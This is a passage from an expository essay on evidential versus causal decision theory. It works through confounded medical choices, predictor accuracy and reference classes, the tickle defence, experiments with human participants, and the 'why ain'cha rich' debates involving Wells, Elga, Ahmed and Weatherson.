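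Defenders of EDT answered that only a naive version of the theory makes this mistake. EDT needs the probability that *this* patient will die if *this* doctor treats her, given everything the doctor knows. That needn't equal the death rate among patients whom other doctors treated. Suppose a doctor has no information about how ill her patient is, so that her decision to treat isn't evidence of severity. Her credence that the patient is very ill is then 0.5 whichever act she conditions on, and EDT gives

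P(death | I treat) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(death | I don't treat) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

These are the interventional figures, so she treats the patient. One defender supported this reply with the example of throwing away expensive things. People who do that are often rich, but someone who considers doing it as an experiment doesn't learn from this that he is rich. The defender later retracted the argument, though at least one other participant still endorsed it.

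Someone on Shpitser's side could ask how the doctor knows that her choice differs from the recorded ones. She has to believe that severity influenced the other doctors' choices and isn't influencing hers, which is a causal belief. Shpitser challenged evidentialists to give a procedure that solves his treatment problems without causal vocabulary. In a comparison he borrowed from Pearl, a complete description of how a cup reflects light is enough to draw the cup from any angle, but not to work out how it would look after someone smashed it.

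Some evidentialists saw no need to avoid causal vocabulary. On their view, an agent can assign credences to rival causal graphs, update them on the records, and use the result to estimate what will happen given her own act. The do-operator is then an estimation tool that anyone may use, like Pythagoras's theorem. She is still an evidentialist, because she will take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The evidentialists seem right that EDT, by definition, specifies what to do with a conditional probability and doesn't require agents to copy it from a table of frequencies. But this defence gives up much of what made EDT attractive to people who distrust the idea of causation. To treat patients sensibly, the evidential doctor needs either the same trial as the causal doctor or the same assumptions about confounders.

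The two doctors can also still disagree. Suppose the evidential doctor can't measure severity but has a vague impression of her patient, and that she tends to treat people who strike her as very ill. She might think there is a 0.7 chance that the patient is very ill if she treats, and a 0.3 chance if she doesn't. Then

P(death | I treat) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295

P(death | I don't treat) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

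EDT now recommends withholding treatment, although the doctor knows that treatment lowers the death rate at every level of severity. An evidentialist can reply, as in the smoking case, that the doctor's choice adds no evidence once she has taken her impression of the patient into account. But if the impression influences her without her noticing, she can't condition on it. A doctor who follows CDT doesn't have this difficulty. She knows that treatment is better in both groups and that her choice can't affect how severe the illness already is, so she doesn't need to know how common severe illness is.

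### Threats that happen only once

A threat from a unique predictor, or from an agent that doesn't exist yet, has no earlier cases to study, whereas medicine has other patients. Nobody has observed what happened to people who refused, and nobody can assign refusal at random and count the penalties. Without data or assumptions, the chance of a penalty could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, whether someone refuses or complies.

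If the penalty is already fixed, CDT can still recommend refusing, because refusing dominates and the agent needs to know only that her choice can't affect the penalty. She may be able to establish this without any records of similar threats, for instance by checking that the penalty is in a sealed order that nobody can reach. EDT also needs an estimate of how much more likely the penalty is if she refuses. With a demand for $1,000 and a penalty of $1 million, it recommends complying if the probability of the penalty is at least 0.001 higher given refusal than given compliance. An agent with no data has little basis for judging so small a difference, or even which probability is higher.

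CDT loses this advantage if punishment would come after the act, as with Roko's AI, because a causal agent then has to estimate how much refusing would raise the chance of punishment. She has no more data about this than the evidential agent has about the corresponding conditional probabilities. She could let a coin decide whether she complies, but she would see only one outcome and have nothing to compare it with.

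## Does a predictor's record tell you the odds in your own case?

Suppose 95% of people comply with a demand, and a predictor forecasts compliance every time. It is right about 95% of people but wrong about everyone who refuses. This record gives an agent no reason to comply, because the predictor never punishes anyone. To apply EDT, she needs to know how often the predictor punishes people who refuse and how often it punishes people who comply. She also needs to be sure that nothing else she knows sets her apart from these people. People usually know something about their own motives, and some philosophers think this knowledge is enough to make EDT agree with CDT.

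### Overall accuracy and conditional accuracy

Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published 1975), read the claim that Newcomb's predictor is highly accurate as describing its overall success rate. According to Neal, Levi argued that the problem has no determinate solution on this reading. Neal thinks it more natural to require that the predictor be equally accurate whichever act is chosen.

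A predictor can also mislead without repeating the same forecast. Suppose 1,000 people have faced a demand, with these results:

| | Predicted to comply | Predicted to refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 949 | 1 | 950 |
| Refused | 41 | 9 | 50 |

An agent considering refusal needs to know how often refusers and compliers face a penalty, which she can find by reading across the rows. A penalty was waiting for 9 of the 50 refusers, or 18%, compared with 1 of the 950 compliers. Reading down the columns instead shows how accurate the forecasts were. Nine of the ten people predicted to refuse did so, and 96% of those predicted to comply did so. Overall, the predictor was right about 95.8% of people. With a penalty of $1 million, under EDT she should pay up to about $179,000. If she mistook 95.8% for R, she would pay up to $916,000.

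A record may also leave out one of the options. In the example that Price and Liu discuss, the man who said "Click!" over his letters may have said it over every one. If so, his record for that period doesn't show how many bills he would have found in letters he opened silently. He has to rely on the letters he opened before he began, when he may have received more bills simply because he was buying more.

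### The observer's odds and the participant's

Even a complete record gives only an outside observer's probabilities. Neal distinguishes these from the participant's own probabilities, which must reflect everything she knows. She may know that she hated her decision theory course, or have just remembered Nozick's arguments for taking two boxes. In Neal's version of the problem, none of this should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her act. Ahmed similarly requires that she have no evidence that relevantly distinguishes her from others who face the problem.

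An agent's *reference class* is the group of cases whose frequencies she applies to her own case. She has a good one in the original puzzle, from Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). There, the predictor has often been right about her past choices and about those of many similar people who faced the same boxes.

Without such help, she has to choose between the record for a large group and the record for a smaller group of people more like her. Suppose a predictor has been right about 900 of 1,000 people, with the same accuracy for both acts, but right about only 9 of the 12 who share her profession. Twelve people are too few to tell her much. A coin toss would be right about at least 9 of them about 7% of the time, and a predictor with a true accuracy of 90% would be right about 9 or fewer about 11% of the time.

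This choice matters less when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she might believe she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population that it can't predict. As Neal points out, it is harder to believe she belongs to an unusual 0.01% if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

Private knowledge can make the record irrelevant even when the predictor is very skilful. In another of Neal's examples, participants use a random device to decide whether to take one box. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart but can't foresee the device's result. It fills the box for everyone in the 0.8 group, and is right 80% of the time about each act. But a participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 can work out that her box is full, so her act gives her no further evidence,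 whichever act the device selects.

### A predictor that uses categories

Neal describes how a predictor could work without fantastic technology. It sorts people into categories and finds out what share of each category takes one box. A category might consist of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Height could help the predictor even if it doesn't influence how anyone reasons, because shorter people are more often women, and women might choose differently on average.

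In one of his examples, there are only two categories. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to predict that each person will do what most people in their category do. The predictor then expects everyone in the smaller category to take one box and everyone in the larger category to take two. It correctly predicts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%).

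To make its accuracy equal for one-boxers and two-boxers, the predictor can also predict one box for a random 13.9% of the larger category. It then identifies a few more one-boxers correctly and about 106 more two-boxers incorrectly, which makes it correct for about 77% of each group. No other method using these categories gives a higher equal accuracy. R is then far above 0.5005, the point at which EDT begins to recommend one box, even though the predictor knows only one fact about each person.

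A predictor sometimes has to make odd forecasts to be equally accurate for both acts. Suppose every one-boxer belongs to a category containing a tenth of the population, and 60% of that category take both boxes. The predictor can correctly predict 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers, but only by predicting one box for 94% of the category, even though most people in it take both.

Finding out how each category chooses is harder than counting its members, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money at stake. Neal's predictor therefore tells a trial group that its accuracy is, say, 70%, and bribes witnesses to support the claim. If the group's choices would allow an accuracy of only 65%, the predictor claims a lower figure to new people, and repeats this until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Later participants can then have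 true evidence that the predictor is reliable. Neal admits that the only accuracy it can both claim and achieve might be no better than chance, but he thinks this is unlikely.

Using more attributes should improve the forecasts, but it soon produces too many categories to survey. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million categories. The predictor could instead use a statistical model that assumes the attributes and the choice are related only in pairs. With twenty attributes, that model has 231 parameters to estimate.

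### How much may a participant know?

Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. Cassandra asks a philosophy graduate student only one question, whether she studies philosophy. The student then takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty.

Neal argues that the story, which seems to mock two-boxers, doesn't describe a Newcomb problem. The student's classmates have just scoffed at a contestant who took one box, so she knows how philosophy students choose. She can infer that her box is empty before she decides. Her choice adds no evidence about what is in it, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

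Neal then supposes that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what her classmates think. If she considers herself typical of them, her choice is evidence of how they choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think her background makes her unusual. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being good at predicting former intelligence officers.

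The same limits apply to the category predictor. If a participant knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she can't learn anything more from her act. A member of the smaller category in the table would know that her box was full. If she doesn't know her category, the record still applies to her exactly, even if she knows every other figure. Nearly everyone knows their height and birthplace, but a predictor could use brain volume or a gene instead.

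She might also know her category but not how its members tend to choose. Her own choice is then evidence of how they choose. Neal works through cases with two categories and R = 0.7, in which the participant at first considers every rate of one-boxing equally likely. If the categories are the same size, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy is also 0.7. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, the estimate is 0.717 for someone in the larger category and 0.631 for someone in the smaller. With equal categories, the estimate can fall to 0.562 if she knows a fact about herself that the predictor ignores and that only a fifth of people share.

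These changes would affect how much an evidential agent would pay in the penalty problem. With a penalty of $1 million, she would pay up to $400,000 at R = 0.7 but only $124,000 at R = 0.562, so she would still meet a demand for $1,000. In one of Neal's most lopsided examples, the predictor has a 0.769 chance of being right if the participant takes one box and a 0.287 chance if she takes both. The chance of a full box is therefore 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both. That small difference is enough for EDT to recommend one box, so EDT and CDT can conflict well outside Neal's strict conditions.

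A record can also show no correlation when the act does provide evidence. In Neal's *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the predictor surveys a city and fills every participant's opaque box if most residents would take one box. Otherwise it leaves every box empty. Suppose people in Toronto know that 80% of residents would make the same choice, but have no idea which choice it is. Every participant in the city finds the same thing in the box, so a record of their choices would show no connection between taking one box and finding it full. But a participant who considers herself typical, and who takes one box, should have a credence of

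(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

that most residents would do so too. EDT therefore recommends one box and CDT recommends both.

### Knowing one's own motives

Evidentialists answer the smoking problem with the *tickle defence*, which holds that a craving to smoke already gives the agent any evidence that smoking would. Eells extended this defence to Newcomb problems in general. According to Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells relied on the idea that a common cause can influence what an agent does only by influencing her beliefs and desires.

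Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state that C also influences, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Philosophers call T a *metatickle*. Once we know T, the common cause makes no further difference to the act:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent who knows T for certain should therefore treat A as independent of C. In Eells's account, C was the only reason for the correlation between A and S, so

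P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Her act is no longer evidence about the state, and EDT recommends the dominant act, as CDT does.

We can see how this works in the penalty problem. Suppose a predictor can detect how reluctant people are to give in to demands, and that 1,000 people have faced it:

| | Refused | Suffered the penalty | Complied | Suffered the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very reluctant | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
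| Less reluctant | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 370 | 500 | 130 |

An evidential agent who used the bottom row would take R to be 0.74 and, if the penalty is $1 million, would pay up to $480,000. But within each of the other rows, people who refuse are penalized as often as people who comply. Someone who knows that she is very reluctant has a 90% chance of the penalty whatever she does, and someone who knows that she isn't has a 10% chance. Knowing how reluctant they are lets them adjust for a confounder, so under EDT both should refuse.

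The defence fails if the common cause influences *how* people decide. Participants in Newcomb's problem all want money and believe the same things about the boxes, so Neal thinks their choices must differ because of the decision rules they follow or how well they apply them. In his matching version of the smoking problem, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer, so the lesion must act on people's decision rules, and nobody can tell from a craving whether they have it.

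Eells considered this possibility and rejected it. He thought a rational person would follow the right rule whether or not the common cause was present, because her training and other influences on her rationality would be much stronger than the common cause. Neal answers that this requires people to make no mistakes, and that philosophers have disagreed about decision rules for decades despite careful thought.

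Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for ordinary medical cases, but thinks it absurd that a lesion could act on a decision rule, because the lesion would presumably promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. He seems right that the case is possible, even if no real lesion works this way. An influence on decision rules isn't strange in the predictor case, since education might well affect both how people reason about the boxes and what the predictor can find out about them.

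Bermúdez makes a similar argument, but to show that realistic Newcomb problems don't arise, whereas Eells wanted to defend EDT. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, reports Bermúdez's view that people in realistic cases can obtain all the readily available information about the prediction before they choose, so they learn nothing new from their acts. EDT and CDT then agree, and Bermúdez calls a case a Newcomb problem only if they disagree.

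Gallow suggests that many readers will find this surprising. Calvinists, for example, believe that God settled long ago who will go to heaven, and that resisting temptation is evidence of being chosen. They seem to face a Newcomb problem whenever they are tempted. Bermúdez challenged his opponents to describe a realistic case in full, and Neal offers his category predictor as an answer. The participants in Neal's case can't look up the prediction or work it out from what they know about themselves.

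### Removing the evidence by deliberating

Under Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement, an agent judges each act by the credences she expects to have once she has decided. Suppose the predictor forecasts decisions with R = 0.9, and there is a small chance that the agent will decide to do one thing and then do the other by accident. The chance of a penalty is 0.1 if she has decided to comply and 0.9 if she has decided to refuse, regardless of which act she then performs. Given either decision, refusing is better because it spares her the burden of complying. Only refusing is ratifiable, so this form of EDT recommends it, as CDT does.

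The result depends on what the predictor forecasts. If it can foresee slips as well as decisions, someone who has decided to comply should still regard an accidental refusal as evidence of a penalty. Only complying is then ratifiable. In *Chapter 4*, a text on decision, Jeffrey later returned to acts that are mere symptoms. He looked at how a person's probability judgements change to find what shows that she sees one event as promoting another.

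According to Khan, Simon Huttegger thinks that neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Huttegger attributes this knowledge to deliberation. He starts from Skyrms's model of deliberation and adds that the correlation between the agent's act and the state of the world weakens as she learns about herself.

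In the penalty problem with R = 0.9, the probability of a penalty is at first 0.8 higher given refusal than given compliance. With a demand for $1,000 and a penalty of $1 million, EDT favours complying as long as this difference is more than 0.001. If deliberation reduces the difference to zero, the agent must at some point begin to prefer refusing. Khan shows that in problems with the structure of Newcomb's, how the difference shrinks doesn't affect where the agent's deliberation ends up.

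The Damascus case is less straightforward. Suppose again that the ride to Aleppo lowers the value of going by 8. At first, the man's credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.1 given that he stays and 0.9 given that he goes. If deliberation brings both figures to 0.5, staying is worth 50 and going is worth 42. If it brings them to 0.4, staying is worth 40 and going is worth 52. EDT's advice therefore depends on exactly how self-knowledge changes his credences. Khan concludes that reconciling the theories here requires more questionable assumptions. Huttegger claims only that the two theories agree more widely than philosophers had thought.

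Even in the penalty problem, an agent would have to know herself extremely well. If deliberation removed 99% of the initial difference of 0.8, the remaining 0.008 would still be eight times what EDT needs to recommend complying with a $1,000 demand. When the penalty is very large compared with the cost of complying, almost all of the evidence has to disappear, though not quite all.

### Can an agent predict what she is about to do?

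In Skyrms's and Huttegger's models, a deliberating agent has credences about which act she will choose. Levi and Spohn denied that she can use such credences in deciding. Levi held that deliberating about a choice rules out predicting it, and Spohn proposed the principle that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration.

One argument for their view is that betting odds, which we often use to measure a person's credence, can mislead when she bets on her own choice. An agent who is offered a bet that she will refuse can accept it and then win by refusing. Her willingness to bet shows what she is prepared to do, which may be very different from how likely she thought it was beforehand. Levi also argued that an agent who knew which option was best, and was sure that she would choose rationally, would have to rule out all the others, so they would no longer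 be options for her to consider.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Joyce defended the view that people can have credences about their own acts. Rabinowicz argued that the trouble with bets shows that such credences are hard to measure, not that people lack them. Joyce held that a deliberating agent can believe she will perform an act because she is deciding to, even if her past behaviour suggests otherwise. His version of CDT needs these beliefs because they affect her credences about what a predictor has done.

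For a causal agent, this dispute matters more in Damascus than in the penalty problem. In the penalty problem, she can refuse on dominance grounds without asking how likely she is to refuse. In Damascus she has to consider how likely she is to choose each act, because her credence about the book depends on where she expects to go. An evidential agent needs only the probability of the penalty *given* each act, which she could take from a suitable record without assigning a probability to the act itself. If Levi and Spohn are right, the deliberative versions of the tickle defence face a serious problem, but an agent can still use the basic rule of EDT.

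An agent clearly can predict her own *later* choices, and this causes a difficulty for Joyce. Gallow describes a person who must drink from one of two vials. A predictor with R = 0.6 has poisoned the one it expected her to choose. As in the Damascus case, she can let an unpredictable coin decide, here for a tiny fee. On Joyce's theory, if she chooses between the two vials and the coin all at once, she should not pay, but should pick a vial once both look equally good. But if she must decide whether to use the coin before she can choose a vial herself, the theory implies that she should pay, because her later pick would have a 60% chance of being fatal.

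Joyce can say that picking is an option for the agent's later self in one case but not in the other. Gallow can't see why this should matter, since in both cases her rational deliberation ends before the picking begins, and the picking is equally dangerous. His objection is good, especially since the fee is so small compared with a 10% chance of survival.

Certainty about one's own act also brings back the problem of dividing by zero. Suppose an agent thinks that nine refusers in ten suffer the penalty. As her credence that she will refuse falls from 0.1 to 0.01, her credence that she will refuse *and* suffer the penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.009, so the ratio stays at 0.9. When her credence that she will refuse reaches zero, the ratio becomes 0/0. Some philosophers avoid this by treating conditional probability as basic rather than as a ratio, so that P(penalty | refuse) can remain 0.9 even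 when she is certain to comply. A record of other people's choices would give her a reason to keep that value. Without one, she could assign any probability to the penalty given an act she was certain she would never perform, and no later experience would correct it.

### Experiments with human participants

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) tested whether people would act to get good news about themselves. Volunteers held an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercise. The experimenters told some that people with healthy, long-lasting hearts could bear the cold longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most volunteers changed how long they held out in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to. This is a problem for the tickle defence, which relies on people recognising why they act.

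Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992) gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or none. They told participants that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers. According to the program's stated record, 92% of people who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. On these figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for taking one box and 62.5 for taking both. Of the participants, 65% took only the uncertain box.

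No such program existed, and Neal points out that only about a dollar was at stake. Participants had little reason to think hard or to question what the experimenters told them. Ahmed suggests they may have believed the program detected only their initial inclinations. If so, anyone who knew her own inclination should have taken both boxes under EDT too. Neal sees little evidence that participants believed this about the program.

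Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that correctly predicted 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers from their earlier answers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with others. But the result suggests that ordinary questionnaires might predict these choices better than chance.

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people and a supposed AI predictor. One box held $1 and the other held $3 or nothing. Participants learned nothing about the AI's accuracy, and it made no predictions about them. In the first study, 41 of 100 people took one box when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the contents. The supposed prediction was always "one box", so everyone who took just one could have had another dollar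 by taking both.

The second study had 601 participants, some of whom first discussed their decision-making with a chatbot. This made little difference, as 42% of them took one box, compared with 45% of those who were only told about an AI. With a random generator, 15.3% took one box, whether or not they had watched it work. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39.

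In their third study, 303 people read stories in which a prediction had already decided something, such as a job offer. In the job story, a company withholds an offer from candidates it thinks will interview elsewhere. Its decision is final, and the reader must decide whether to accept another interview. Across three such stories, 26.7% chose the equivalent of one box when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

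Naito and Shirado interpret the results as a shift towards evidential reasoning, but participants' stated beliefs only partly support this. With these payoffs, EDT recommends one box only if R is above two-thirds. In the second study, participants on average expected the AI to match their choice about 62% or 63% of the time, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Participants also gave estimates only for the choice they had made. For EDT to recommend one box, someone who took one box and expected the AI to be right 62% of the time would also need to think it at least 71% accurate about people who took both.

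In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For about half of them it always predicted one box, and for the rest it always predicted two. The share of people taking one box stayed about the same in the first group but fell to about 31% by the last round in the second. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed.

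By the last round, the AI that always predicted two boxes was right about roughly 69% of people. It was right about everyone who took both boxes and wrong about everyone who took one, so it was no better at distinguishing the two groups than the predictor who always forecasts compliance. A participant who saw only that its accuracy was rising might conclude that it was learning to predict her choice. If she compared its forecasts for the two groups, she would see that they were the same, so she could take both boxes even under EDT.

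## Do the punishments that causal agents suffer count against their theory?

A good predictor punishes people who follow CDT far more often than people who follow EDT, but this doesn't by itself show that CDT gives bad advice. The predictor treated the two groups differently before anyone chose, so a causal theorist can say that each refuser made the best of what she faced. Philosophers have therefore looked for cases where everybody has the same chances, and Sjölander has proposed comparing theories by what would happen if a whole population had to follow each one. By that measure, EDT usually does better in the penalty problem if the imposed theory affects the prediction even slightly. But this result concerns what to teach people, and a causal theorist can accept it while still giving the same advice to someone whose penalty is already fixed.

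### The average losses

Suppose again that R = 0.9, the demand is for $1,000 and the penalty is $1 million. Out of 1,000 people who comply, 100 suffer the penalty, and out of 1,000 who refuse, 900 do. Compliers therefore lose $101,000 on average and refusers lose $900,000. Followers of EDT comply and followers of CDT refuse, so the causal agents lose $799,000 more on average. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agents win $799,000 more on average. Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart.

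Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), considers two ways to turn the taunt into an argument. The first uses the premise that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected return. This premise assumes that EDT is correct, because an act's expected return here is its evidential expected utility. The second argument is better. Its premises are that followers of EDT end up richer and that the best explanation for this is that EDT gives better advice.

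### Did the two groups face the same choice?

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The same reply works for penalties. Of the 1,000 refusers, 900 had to lose either $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 and chose the smaller loss. Of the 1,000 compliers, 900 could have lost nothing but chose to lose $1,000.

Wells supports this reply with a case in which the opaque box contains $1 million if an observer judged that the participant has blue eyes. A blue-eyed participant who takes one box every month will become much richer than a green-eyed participant who takes both. His greater wealth doesn't show that he chose better, since he left $1,000 behind each time. Wells suggests that Newcomb's predictor might similarly scan for a brain property that one-boxers tend to have.

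Wells acknowledges that the eye-colour case isn't a counterexample to EDT. Participants know the colour of their own eyes, so their acts give them no evidence about the box, and EDT also recommends taking both. But the case shows that the people who end up richer haven't always chosen better. An evidentialist needs to explain why wealth is a better guide in Newcomb's problem.

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, writes out the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who took one box, and Chloe, who took two. Erica asks how each of them would do on average if they faced the same choice many times. Chloe objects that Erica would have more money in front of her in those repetitions. The penalty problem allows four such averages:

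| | Average loss if a penalty is waiting 10% of the time | Average loss if a penalty is waiting 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 101,000 | 901,000 |
| Refuse | 100,000 | 900,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree about all four numbers but disagree about which ones to compare when judging who chose well. Erica would compare 101,000 with 900,000, because compliers are usually in the left column and refusers in the right. Chloe would compare numbers in the same column, where refusing is always $1,000 better.

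Erica has to restrict her comparison too. In an earlier round of their game, a contestant called Fred saw $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another. He took only the $100, as the predictor had expected. Erica saw that her own first cup was empty and took the $10. Fred ended up richer, but Erica denies that he chose better. She says he faced a different choice, because two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence and desires. This standard excludes Fred but not Chloe, who knew exactly what Erica knew about the boxes. Chloe thinks the contents of the boxes should matter too.

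Ahmed's *Frankfurt Cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019) argues against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million. In a typical Frankfurt case, an example from debates about free will, a man votes as he wishes, unaware that a device would have forced him to vote that way if it had detected any sign that he was about to do otherwise. Many philosophers say that he had no opportunity to vote differently. But he gave no such sign, so the device was never going to interfere. If we hold this fixed, as causal theorists hold the prediction fixed, he did have the opportunity. Ahmed argues that anyone who makes that claim about two-boxers must also say that this man had an opportunity to vote differently. Causal theorists can accept this, since CDT doesn't depend on the usual reading of Frankfurt cases.

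### Two ridiculous professors

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, wrote a one-act play in which a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, visits a professor from each side. Professor Causey keeps putting his finger in electrical outlets and getting shocked. He explains that these are special outlets, which scan the brain of anyone who approaches and choose one of two programs:

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
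|---|---|---|
| Don't touch | worse shock | nothing |
| Touch | regular shock | pleasant melody |

Touching is better in both columns, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. The scanners are so accurate that, as far as he knows, nobody has ever heard the melody or felt the worse shock. Students who haven't taken his advanced course leave the outlets alone and get no shock. Causey recently learned that the outlets upstairs are ordinary, so he had been shocking himself there for no benefit.

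A week later, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at Neutra for Neutra's own good. A device on the ceiling predicted the week before whether she would fire. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it immediately gave Neutra twenty shocks, each as painful as the stun gun's.

| | Device predicted a shock today | Device predicted no shock today |
|---|---|---|
| Shock her | 1 shock in total | 21 shocks in total |
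| Don't shock her | 0 shocks in total | 20 shocks in total |

This is a penalty problem with c = 1 and L = 20, so EDT recommends firing if R is above 0.525. Evidentia admits that the shock won't do any good. Neutra remembers whether she received the twenty shocks and, either way, doesn't want another. When Neutra tries to say what happened, Evidentia covers her ears, because knowing would remove her reason to fire, and the device would probably have foreseen this. An administrator then says that the device scanned Neutra by mistake and that any earlier shocks went to Evidentia. Evidentia agrees that Neutra should now fire at her, but hopes she won't.

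Neutra thinks both professors are crazy. But their choices have the same structure, and few decision theorists hold a view on which both are irrational. Elga thinks the details of the stories mislead us in at least one case. For example, we may suspect that Causey's outlets are ordinary and that Evidentia's device is only a smoke detector. If the professors took these suspicions seriously enough, stopping would be rational under both CDT and EDT. Elga concludes that anyone who fully defends either theory has to explain why the opposite answer is so tempting.

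A causal theorist can reply that Causey usually cannot avoid a shock, and that his real mistake may be to keep working in that building. An evidentialist can use the tickle defence and say that Evidentia could sense whatever the device had detected. Neither reply makes the professor it defends look much less ridiculous. The play gives us a reason not to treat Causey's repeated shocks as decisive against CDT, because an equally vivid story makes EDT look just as bad.

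### A case with equal opportunities

Wells argues that wealth is a good guide when everyone has the same chances, and that in one such case EDT does worse. He begins with a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. An agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, while people who pay lose $2,000. Paying is a mistake, and the coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque.

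Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the coin has determined what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it. If the box contains the cheque and the predictor forecasts that she won't pay, it turns the light on. If the box contains the bill and the predictor forecasts that she will pay, it leaves the light off. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without seeing it.

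Suppose the predictor is perfect. For every 1,000 people who look at the light and then pay for the box, and every 1,000 who look and take it for free, the results are:

| | Number who see it on | Their average result | Number who see it off | Their average result | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | 250 | +3,000 | 750 | −3,667 | −2,000 |
| Take it for free | 750 | +2,667 | 250 | −4,000 | +1,000 |

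Among people who see the light on, those who pay for the box do better than those who don't, and the same is true among people who see it off. EDT therefore recommends paying in both cases. But people who pay do $3,000 worse overall because most of them see the light off, which makes this another case of Simpson's paradox.

An evidential agent who can foresee this will pay the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A causal agent looks at the light and still takes the box for free, since paying can't change what is in it, and gains $1,000 on average. Because both had the same chance of a cheque from the coin toss, Wells thinks EDT's bad advice best explains the difference.

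The case requires a very good predictor. Wells shows that it still works if R = 0.99, but with these amounts EDT recommends paying for the box only if R is above about 0.968. An evidentialist might also say that the agent's real problem is that she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal agent can't bind herself either and still does better.

### Ahmed's answer

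Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which EDT does worse. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers his own case in which the opportunities are equal and CDT does worse.

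Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's complaint about the first stage of Wells's case. When the agents decide whether to look at the light, the evidential agent expects to follow EDT afterwards and the causal agent expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look. Both would pay the fee if both expected to pay for the box after looking, and neither would if both expected to take it for free.

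Weatherson doesn't think this rescues the evidentialist's argument, because the agents in Newcomb's problem have different expectations too. The causal agent expects an empty box and the evidential agent expects a full one. If this kind of difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it should also make the comparison in Newcomb's problem unfair.

An evidentialist can reply that in Newcomb's problem, the agents agree about the probability of a full box *given* each act, and these are the only probabilities that EDT uses. At the first stage of Wells's case, however, the agents disagree about what would follow if they looked. Ahmed's complaint therefore doesn't undermine the usual argument for one-boxing as easily as Weatherson suggests.

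But Weatherson also has an example that avoids the complaint. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has perfectly predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says Up | 40 | 28 |
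| Tails, says Down | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, every theory recommends Up. If it lands tails, a player whose strategy is to say Up anyway doesn't reveal how the coin landed, so the demon guesses at random and she gets 34 on average. A player whose strategy is to say Down on tails does reveal it, and gets 44. EDT therefore recommends Down on tails, and its followers average (40 + 44) / 2 = 42 over the whole game.

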